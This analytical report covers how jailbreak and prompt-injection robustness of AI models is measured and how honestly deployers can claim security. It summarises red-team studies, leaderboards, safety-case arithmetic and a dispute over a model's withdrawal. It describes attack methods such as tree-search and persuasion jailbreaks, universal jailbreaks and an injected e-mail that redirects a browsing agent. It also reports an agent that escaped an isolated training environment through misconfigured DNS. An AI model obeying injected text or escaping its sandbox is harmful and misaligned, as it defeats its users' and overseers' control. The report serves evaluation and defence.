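Developers have made progress on their own products. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that success rates for prompt injection declined during the year. But these rates depend heavily on where the agent works and how many times the attacker can try.

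In Anthropic's test results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, attackers' success depended on the setting and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack the model in a restricted coding environment failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

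If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached a 78.6% success rate after only eight tries. So here too, some of the attacker's goals were much harder than others, and a handful of attempts is enough for the easy ones.

Coding agents also turned out to be less safe than the perfect score suggested. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on these agents. With 200 attempts per scenario, 2.09% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Fable 5. When Anthropic released the model behind Fable 5, it reported that the model had achieved the best result so far on a separate injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic still judged the model broadly comparable to its recent predecessors at withstanding attacks on agents.

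Far more coding attacks succeeded in the September 2026 tests of Fable 5.1 than in tests of the earlier release, but the tests may have differed in their attackers and safeguards, so the increase doesn't show that security collapsed between releases. Within the September tests, the success rate rose about sixfold after Gray Swan trained its attacker for longer, even though the product stayed the same. A low score therefore soon becomes outdated unless the testers keep improving the attack.

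### Jailbreaks and the price of an expert's time

The best-documented defence against jailbreaks is Anthropic's series of classifiers. The company's researchers wrote a "constitution" of principles about which content is harmful and which is acceptable, and used it to generate artificial training examples. They explained in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that they can respond to a new threat by changing the constitution and generating more examples. They also trained the classifiers on many harmless requests to reduce false positives.

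That paper's title refers to "thousands of hours of red teaming", in which people deliberately tried to break the system. Anthropic put the classifiers into a product in May 2025. The January 2026 version was harder for testers to break, refused fewer legitimate requests and cost much less to run. Cunningham and colleagues next want to let the classifiers directly influence the model's choice of tokens, and to use automated attacks to produce better training data.

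A defence that disrupts few legitimate requests overall can still heavily burden particular users. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions would send a user to the weaker Opus 4.8. A biologist could therefore lose access to the best model for half a day's work, even if few other customers do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. This is more informative than a success rate because it measures the effort an attack takes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known technique. The second took over seven hours, roughly forty times as long, and required a new technique. AISI expects a novice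 to need far longer.

But it also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Once jailbroken, the systems answered about as accurately as similar models without safeguards. The improvement was also uneven. Some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and even on well-defended systems, it was often much easier to get answers to requests outside biology.

The seven hours do not measure how long an outsider would need, because OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, a model with some of its protections removed, and the private reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some defences so that testers could attack the others separately. A criminal with a customer account has none of this help and can lose the account, but may have more than seven hours to spend.

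Two results from 2026 suggest that experts could still bypass the defences. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including in long sessions with the model acting as an agent. In February, UK AISI also announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

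Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, although researchers keep finding new ones. Security therefore depends partly on how quickly a company learns of each jailbreak, which isn't measured by the hours an expert needs to find one.

### The best and worst products in 2026

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, compared several companies' products in July 2026 in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into complete attacks. They assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced attacker chose the combinations for another 500.

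Each attack first had to work on at least half of eight harmful requests in a subject, then on half of 24 others. Attacks that passed both rounds were then tried on 72 requests. The researchers called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of those in any one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
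|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs is too large to be an artefact of the method. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5. Random search had already found most of the same weaknesses, which suggests that the model's developer could have found them with little effort. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), every weakness belonged to a known class of attack that already has a defence.

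The announcement also describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every subject, but the technical report required an attack to work in only one. Most of the attacks found at random worked in only one subject. The estimated cost for cyber requests alone was $24.

No successes in 1,000 random attacks is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. With more than 100 million possible combinations, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain if the sample was roughly representative. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost to someone who searches in the same way with FAR.AI's tools, not the price of the cheapest attack. It also partly reflects what the developer charges for access to the model.

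Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target, because these were too expensive to run at that scale. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that this was deliberately not the hardest possible test. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although the UK institute's experts had already found one. OpenAI may have patched that flaw before FAR.AI ran its tests in late June, but a clean result against attacks that don't adapt wouldn't show whether it had.

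In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used adaptive attacks on three Anthropic models. The study began in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and Franco later added Fable 5.1. It covered 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from insults to malware. The attacker was an uncensored open-weight model running without human help. In the strongest attack, it explored a tree of prompts, extending the branches that seemed to be working. In a persuasion attack, it reworded the request once, without feedback, for example by appealing to authority. Franco also used fixed attacks, which disguised requests with codes and templates.

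| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Attacks were far more successful when they adapted. Fixed disguises almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models, while tree search worked on hundreds of requests. About half of tree search's successes against both Fable models came at the first step.

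Fable 5 withstood every attack in FAR.AI's study but produced hundreds of harmful answers in Franco's. The results are compatible because the studies tested different things. FAR.AI looked for a single attack that would make the model answer most harmful requests on a subject. Franco let the attacker write a new prompt for each request, and most of the requests fell outside the subjects that Anthropic guards most heavily. On cybersecurity, the two main attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time against Fable 5 and 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8.

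Customers can't assume that a new version of a model is as secure as the old one. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the least robust overall. It did worse than Fable 5 on nine of ten kinds of harm, and the attacks got it to help with psychological manipulation 45.6% of the time. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the difference. But a stronger attacker should have done better on every kind of harm, and tree search was only about half as successful against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5 on child safety, one of Fable 5's weakest areas.

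The most recent results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses attacks from the company's public competitions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave help with chemical weapons on 1.4% of attempts and with biological weapons on 2.9%. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%. In a competition later that month, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for the most robust of 24 models to 11.4% for the least robust.

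Gray Swan also reports that 4,508 people made a combined 5.7 million attempts on its systems, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. All the successes came from 1,179 people, about a quarter of the total, so the success rate for most people was zero.

### Why the figures don't form one ranking

GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% and Fable 5's 5.0% don't show that Astra is more secure, because the tests measure different things.

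| Source | What the main figure counts | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Share of test cases in which the attack works | Adaptive, with no limit on computation |
| UK AISI | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | Adaptive, by people with inside access |
| Timm and colleagues | Cost of finding an attack that works on at least 75% of a subject | Fixed combinations |
| Franco | Share of requests on which an attack works | Adaptive and fixed, reported separately |
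| Gray Swan | Share of single attempts that work | Taken from public competitions |

"Attempt" has several meanings. Gray Swan counts breaks per attempt. Franco counts an entire tree search as one attempt, though the search may send the model many prompts. If an attacker had an independent 2.9% chance of success on every try, 24 tries would give about an even chance of at least one success. A product measured per try can therefore look safer than one measured per request, even when it is weaker.

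An attack's measured success rate depends about as much on the judge as on the attacker. The original version of Franco's study, *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), used three AI judges and reported that the tree search succeeded 11.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. The revised version used five judges and required four to agree, which reduced the figure to 8.5%. Individual judges differed far more, with one confirming 66.5% of the apparent jailbreaks and another confirming 20.0% of the same set.

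Franco also reported how the results would change with other voting rules, pooling the tree search and persuasion attacks.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 ranks first under every rule, but which of the other two ranks last depends on the rule. Some answers were hard even for a person to judge. In a typical one, the model declined to help with emotional abuse but then listed the tactics as things "to recognise", and a judge who read only the opening would call it a refusal.

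Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human labels on 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of the real successes. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. The leaderboard probably undercounts universal jailbreaks on the weak models and could have missed a few on the strong ones.

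Results can also depend on which part of the product is tested. In OpenAI's tests on its own collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. Yet Sol is one of the two models that withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI measured the model's own refusals on prompts chosen to be difficult, whereas FAR.AI attacked the whole product, including classifiers that can block an answer even when the model doesn't refuse.

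Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search came largely from refusing more often. Fable 5 returned a blank response to 44% of Franco's prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that got an answer, tree search succeeded about equally often against both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. The distinction hardly matters for security, since a blank response still stops the attacker. But it would be a serious problem for honest customers if the same safeguards also blocked their requests, and a test made up entirely of harmful requests can't measure whether that happens.

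The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subject, giving more weight to the refusals. A model that refused everything would therefore lose marks. The firm tests closed models through their developers' services and open-weight models without safety classifiers, which is sensible because a motivated attacker would do the same. But the index uses common attack techniques, and more sophisticated ones are planned for later versions. A high score is therefore evidence that a model judges requests well under common attacks, but little evidence that it would withstand a persistent expert.

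MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, has proposed measuring how much an attack changes a model's behaviour. Its benchmark subtracts the share of acceptable answers under attack from the share without an attack, using the same graders both times. This removes some of the effect of a lenient grader, but the difference can mislead on its own. A model that falls from 95% to 80% has a larger gap than one that falls from 82% to 80%, although they are equally unsafe under attack. MLCommons also wants testers to classify attacks by how they work, because two groups that report testing "jailbreaks" may have tested quite different attacks.

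### Do better models resist better?

There is only weak evidence that models become harder to fool simply by becoming more capable. If they did, the problem might shrink without much special effort. In 2025, the UK institute and Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people attacked AI agents. The institute compared the agents' robustness with their models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097).

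UK AISI attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. It also points out that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the company hasn't improved its monitors to match, because the attacker and the model can communicate in a language or code that the monitors don't understand.

Giving models time to reason seems more promising. Timm and colleagues state that higher reasoning settings generally make models harder to jailbreak. A model that works through a request before answering has more chance to detect a problem, and a monitor can check the reasoning before the user sees an answer. Timm and colleagues relied on this effect when choosing test settings but didn't measure it separately, so the leaderboard doesn't show how large it is.

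Their comparison of two versions of Grok fits the view that security has to be built subject by subject. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the newer version was at least as vulnerable as the older one.

Gleave, whose organisation makes a living by breaking safeguards, has worked on attacks of this kind for a decade and until recently was fairly pessimistic about defending against them. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the rise of reasoning models helped change his mind. The record so far supports the narrower conclusion that companies that invest heavily in layered defences get much better results on the subjects they choose to defend.

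The trade-off between safety and usefulness can also improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. These results come from OpenAI's own tests, but they match what Anthropic found with its second set of classifiers.

### When AI systems search for the attacks

The fortyfold rise in the time experts need to get past defences is the best evidence that the defences are working, but it is also the evidence that automation could weaken most. Seven hours of a specialist's work is expensive because few people have the skill, whereas a program with that skill can run all night on many machines at once.

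Automated attackers were already effective by 2026. Franco's attacker needed no expert and ran on an open-weight model of about 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is more worrying for developers because it produces universal jailbreaks against strong systems. In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 tests, the crowd outperformed the search program, but models have improved so much since then that it would be unwise to assume the crowd still has the advantage.

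Defenders can also automate attacks. OpenAI used intensive automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and improve its classifiers. For GPT-6 Astra, it repeated the jailbreaks from earlier tests to check that they no longer worked, and ran new searches with its latest attacking models. A developer has the advantage of being able to search before release, see inside the model, and keep attacking without losing access. But it has to find and fix every serious weakness, because an attacker needs only one, and each fix may block more legitimate work.

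Automation can't easily remove the need to try attacks on the real product. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive methods are expensive because they query the target repeatedly. On a hosted service, the provider can also record those queries. Suppose a search sends 100,000 prompts that the classifiers block before it finds one that works, and the provider closes any account after 20 blocked prompts. The attacker then needs 5,000 accounts. Cheaper computing wouldn't reduce that number, but a better search would, and stolen accounts would make it easier to reach. The provider gains this advantage only if it acts on blocked prompts as well as logging them.

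The same protection is weaker against prompt injection. An attacker can open an ordinary account with the same e-mail assistant as the victim, send hostile messages to it, and refine them until one works. To the provider, this looks like a customer who receives a lot of malicious e-mail, which isn't grounds for suspension. The message may then work against someone else on the first attempt. Attacks developed on an open-weight model leave no trail, and some will also work on closed models.

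The expert hours needed for an attack will probably fall, perhaps quickly, while the number of accounts and detectable attempts needed could keep rising if providers close attackers' accounts. No published test yet shows how these two trends combine. To find out, testers would need to attack successive products with the best automated attacker available at each date, with all safeguards and account closures active, and report the expert hours, accounts and attempts each success took.

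## What deployers can honestly claim

The seller of an assistant built on a language model can truthfully tell a bank or hospital quite a lot about how well the product withstands hostile prompts, as long as each claim specifies the attacker, the test and the date. But the seller can't truthfully promise that nobody will ever jailbreak it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can anyone support it today? |
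|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can jailbreak this model" | A proof that covers every possible input | No |
| "These testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" | A record of who tested, what access they had and what counted as success | Yes |
| "We block this known technique in 99% of cases" | Trials of many variants of the technique | Yes, for that technique |
| "An attacker of this kind would need about this much time or money" | Tests by several attackers who adapt, both people and programs | Roughly, and not for long |
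| "The agent can't send data outside, whatever it reads" | An inspection of every route out of the system | Yes, for some narrow agents |

Nobody has proved that a general-purpose model can resist every jailbreak, and Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to them. A deployer's claim that testers found no universal jailbreak remains true even if someone finds one later, so an old result can mislead customers unless the seller says when the test took place.

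The fourth claim is the most useful to a buyer, who can compare the time or money an attack takes with what the attacker would gain, but it is hard to get right. A seller would be wrong to quote UK AISI's seven hours or FAR.AI's $14,000 as the minimum an attack requires, because a better method might need much less.

The fifth claim can be the strongest, since it doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, but a single forgotten route makes it false. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that in September 2026 an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot from a training environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. It got out through DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, which OpenAI had misconfigured. Nobody had attacked this agent, but an injected one could use an overlooked route the same way. Monitoring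 detected the problem within 15 minutes, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

### What a test with no failures can show

If a company runs 10,000 attacks on its product and none works, the true success rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^10,000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.03%. At any higher rate, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 0.03% the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this bound.

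A rate of 0.03% still allows 300 successes in a million attempts. To reduce the bound to one in a million, the company would need about three million trials without a successful attack. A single success among the original 10,000 would raise the bound to about 0.047%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers made their 10,000 prompts by rewording each of 50 harmful requests in 200 ways. If the product either resists every version of a request or fails on all of them, the company has effectively run only 50 independent trials, and the bound is 5.8%.

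Similar arithmetic works for hours of testing. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, according to ITPro. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, 1,000 hours without one gives a 95% upper bound on that rate of about one every 333 hours. Equally skilled attackers who spent 10,000 hours in total could then find as many as 30 on average.

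But the rate probably isn't constant. An expert who has studied a product for months is likely to achieve more in an hour than someone who has just started. One thousand people working for an hour each would be a much weaker test than five experts working for 200 hours each, though a seller could describe both as 1,000 hours.

Even a perfectly run test of random prompts gives little protection against attackers who choose their own. Let D be the distribution from which the testers drew their prompts, and Q the distribution of the attacker's prompts. If no prompt is more than w times as common in Q as in D, then

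Pr[success under Q] ≤ w · Pr[success under D].

If the bound under D is 0.03% and w is 10, the attacker's success rate is at most 0.3%. Once w passes about 3,300, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which is uninformative. An attacker who finds one prompt that works will send it every time, and if that prompt makes up a billionth of D, w is a billion.

Against Fable 5, Franco's adaptive tree search succeeded more than 100 times as often as the fixed disguises. More trials of the fixed disguises would have given a more precise estimate of their success rate, but no information about the tree search.

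### From testers' hours to expected harm

A customer or regulator ultimately wants to know how much harm the remaining jailbreaks will cause. Engineers in other industries answer such questions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds for AI misuse. A developer can argue that the model can't give dangerous help, or that it can but safeguards control it adequately.

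Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out an example of the second kind. Their hypothetical developer goes through these steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of requests that someone planning a large-scale attack would be likely to make.
2. A red team tries to get answers from the protected model. The developer records how many requests each member fulfils and how long that takes, grading each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's).
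3. Testers who would have lost their accounts keep them, but the developer adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.
4. The developer combines the results into a curve E(r), the time an attacker must spend evading safeguards to get r answers.
5. A mathematical model converts that delay into expected harm.

The last step begins with the unprotected model. Let p(t) be the chance that a novice who spends time t on an attack succeeds, f(t) the distribution of how long novices are willing to spend, a the number of attempts a year, and L the average damage from a success. Expected annual harm is

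a · L · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Safeguards change p. If an attacker gets Q answers a day from the unprotected model, r answers take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days, for a total of r/Q + E(r), and some attackers give up before then. The developer subtracts the harm that would have occurred without the assistant to get the risk that the assistant adds.

For example, suppose 100 novices a year attempt an attack. Each needs 100 answers from a model, and those who get them all have a 10% chance of success. An unprotected model gives them five answers a day, so the project takes 20 days. If half of them persist that long, we would expect five successes a year. Now suppose safeguards add two days per answer. The project then takes 220 days, and only one novice in 100 persists, so expected successes fall to 0.1 a year. If we would expect 0.05 successes a year without any model, the protected model adds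 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years.

The weakest part of this argument is probably the estimate of how long people would persist. If five novices in 100 would keep going for 220 days, the added risk would be nine times as high, and red teaming would not reveal the mistake. Clymer and colleagues take such figures from surveys of experts. They acknowledge that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and some false assumptions. They suggest erring on the side of caution, but warn that too much caution leads to false alarms and needless burdens on companies.

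The argument also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so a developer needs separate evidence about skilled criminals and governments. It assumes that the red team's requests represent what attackers would ask, which is harder to ensure when there are many ways to cause harm. It also assumes that attempts are independent, though one published jailbreak could help every attacker.

In the example above, a published universal jailbreak that took a day to learn would cut the project from 220 days to 21. Expected successes would return to nearly five a year. A safety case written at launch could become wrong as soon as such a jailbreak was published, so Clymer and colleagues make monitoring part of the argument. In their example, the developer keeps paying the red team after release and lets it search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as real attackers would. If the forecast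 risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues chose a month arbitrarily, then simulated what would happen if all the safeguards suddenly failed. With their example figures, risk took three months to exceed the limit, because a novice's project takes a long time even with full help. That reasoning doesn't work for attacks that need only a few answers or a few days, as many cyberattacks may. They leave such attacks as an open problem, so a developer can make this kind of case more convincingly for biological weapons than for hacking.

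Developers' safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to match that rigour. It discusses the risks of training new models, but the difficulty it cites, that each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour, also applies to misuse. For now, a developer can honestly present a safety case as its best estimate, with its assumptions stated, but not as a measurement.

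### Ratings for burglary-resistant safes

Safe makers sell products with ratings such as TL-15, which means that the safe resisted attack with tools for 15 minutes. They don't promise that nobody can break in. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes a test in which two skilled attackers try to open the door or cut a hole of at least six square inches. The clock runs only while they are using their tools. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the attackers have the manufacturing blueprints and can take a safe apart beforehand.

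The ratings also specify which tools are used and which part of the safe is attacked. A TL-30 safe has to last 30 minutes against a longer list of tools that includes power saws. These ratings cover only the door and front face, so a burglar who cuts through the back may need less time. The standard from the American safety-testing organisation UL (2009) has separate classes for safes whose bodies are also tested, and for those that resist torches or explosives.

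Buyers can then match a safe's rating to the value of its contents. NAVFAC, the US Navy's engineering command, lists a TL-15 safe for cash between $7,500 and $50,000, and a TL-30 safe for larger amounts. Half an hour of resistance may be enough if guards will arrive in ten minutes. Monitoring can serve the same purpose as guards for a hosted model if someone acts on the alerts.

AI companies could copy much of this. A comparable label might be "two specialists with inside access needed seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for biology, September 2026". Like the safe rating, it would show buyers the attackers' skill and knowledge, the target, and how long the attack took. It would also make clear that other subjects, like the back of the safe, might be easier to attack.

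However, a burglar who spends 30 minutes drilling through one safe has to start again on the next, whereas someone who spends seven hours finding a jailbreak can give it to thousands of people, who then need only minutes. Tools for attacking models also improve much faster than drills, and developers change their models every few months. A label for a model would therefore need an expiry date, and the developer would have to withdraw the label as soon as a working jailbreak became public.

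### OpenAI on its browser and its safeguards

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that can click and type in its user's web browser. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to plant instructions for the agent. The attacker could test each attack in a simulator and use the results, including the agent's private reasoning, to revise it. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious e-mail made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

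OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks, but said that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It presented its aim as making attacks harder and more expensive. This is an honest account of the evidence, but the post gives no success rate or attack cost from before or after the update, so customers can't tell how much the agent improved.

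OpenAI also wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". That is true of the model's behaviour, but ordinary software around the model can still provide some guarantees. OpenAI advises people to use the agent logged out of websites when the task doesn't require an account. If that mode works as described, OpenAI could safely promise that a malicious page can't make the agent send e-mail from an account it isn't logged in to.

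OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company protects its models from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞, the company relies on defence in depth, combining training, blocking and monitoring with limits on what a model can access. OpenAI conceded that, during research, it can't yet depend on a model's training alone to prevent harm. It also said that outsiders test its most capable models before release.

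These are mostly promises about procedure. They are easier to keep than promises about results, and outsiders can check some of them, but a customer can't use them to estimate how likely a jailbreak is.

The details of a promise matter. OpenAI, for example, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but that figure excludes the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do. In the September incident, a person began checking three minutes after the monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work.

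### Anthropic on Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described the model's safeguards as "robust enough for a general release", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. This is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so no test could prove it. Anthropic also warned customers that it expected adversaries, such as criminals who could profit from cyberattacks, to be "motivated to try to circumvent our safety measures", as SecurityWeek reported.

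The claim about 1,000 hours of testing is supportable, but it depends on what "universal jailbreak" means. Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that Fable 5 had been "liberated" and posted answers about explosives and other sensitive subjects. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon. It found that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public.

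Anthropic's definition is reasonable for judging danger, but it is narrower than the usual one, under which talking a model out of a refusal is already a jailbreak. A company that uses a narrow definition should publish it before anyone claims a success. Otherwise it can dismiss any inconvenient finding by saying it isn't a real jailbreak. Anthropic published a detailed list for cybersecurity in July, after the dispute. It wants the classifiers to block all requests for ransomware, for example, but doesn't use them against ordinary fraud or cheating in games. Customers can use the list to tell which failures would contradict the company's claims.

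After the government's intervention, Anthropic reported that a new classifier blocked one technique "in over 99% of cases". This figure covers only the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported, not jailbreaks in general. To assess it, a customer would need to know how many cases Anthropic tried and whether the testers could vary the technique to avoid the classifier. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success in 69 attempts. Anthropic added that what got through wasn't detailed enough to help an attacker. If that is right, it matters more than the percentage.

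### Two overclaims, rewritten

In the same post, Anthropic contrasted Fable 5 with Mythos 5, the less restricted version, whose hacking skills exceed those of nearly all human experts. Fable 5, it wrote, "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". But the two products share one underlying model, so the capabilities are present, and the safeguards are there to keep users from reaching them. Since Anthropic also expected that people would find some harmful jailbreaks, it could more accurately have written:

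> We designed Fable 5's safeguards to block the hacking capabilities that distinguish Mythos 5. As of June 30, 2026, we consider every jailbreak reported to us minor, and we know of no universal one. We expect people to find jailbreaks more serious than these, and we will try to fix them before criminals can use them.

The other overclaim is a journalist's paraphrase. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had tested the model extensively to "ensure that Fable 5 cannot be easily jailbroken". Testing can find weaknesses but can't ensure that none are left, and "easily" could mean ten minutes or ten weeks. A version that the evidence supports would be:

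Before the launch in June 2026, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and didn't find one. They may have missed one, and the result doesn't rule out jailbreaks that work on only a few requests.

Both rewrites are longer and less reassuring than the originals, but they would still have been true if someone had found a universal jailbreak the following week.

### Deceptive claims and business contracts

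In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that make false or unsupported claims about security, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. The commission considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions, and it doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. A company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If it advertises that tests prove something, it must have tests that do.

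The FTC has already applied these rules to AI products. In 2025, it alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although the detector was only 53% accurate on general text in independent tests. It had been developed for academic writing, so part of the problem was that Workado's claim covered kinds of text the detector wasn't built for. A deployer would make a similar mistake by testing its product on a fixed list of old jailbreaks and advertising that it blocks 99% of attacks.

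The FTC also protects organisations that buy products, not just consumers. In 2024, it accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI-based scanners detected weapons. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a pupil later used in a stabbing at a school. The settlement prohibited unsupported claims about the scanners and allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. Neither case involved hostile prompts, but the same principle applies to claims about resisting them. "Nobody can jailbreak this model" is a factual claim, and no seller has a reasonable basis for it. A misleading headline generally remains misleading even if the small print admits that safeguards can fail.

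Contracts usually promise business customers much less than advertisements do. Software suppliers commonly provide their products "as is" and limit their liability, often to about a year's fees. Many contracts also state that the written terms are the entire agreement, which makes it harder for a customer to rely on what a salesperson said. A hospital that loses patients' records through a prompt injection might therefore recover only a fraction of its losses, even if the supplier described its assistant as secure.

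A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for terms that the supplier can keep. The supplier can agree to report serious jailbreaks within a set number of days, to leave specified safeguards switched on, and to give notice before replacing the model. Notice is useful because a newer model can be easier to attack, as Fable 5.1 was in Franco's tests. For a narrow agent, the supplier can also guarantee that the software will, for example, send e-mail only to addresses the customer has approved.

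Many deployers build their products on another company's model. They control their own software and permissions, but the developer can change the model or its classifiers. Deployers who promise their customers more than they were promised by the developer will have to cover the difference if an attack succeeds.

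## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreaks

In June 2026, a report of one jailbreak led to a US government order that kept Claude Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no agreed way to settle the question. The public evidence supports Anthropic's view that the reported outputs would have given attackers little help, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

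### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. The documents published with Fable 5 disclosed a jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that UK AISI had developed one for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

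Soon after the release, the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic disputed this, telling SecurityWeek that Pliny had only got the model to continue after it refused, which doesn't disable the separate classifiers. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous material. Outsiders can't check this because only Anthropic has the logs.

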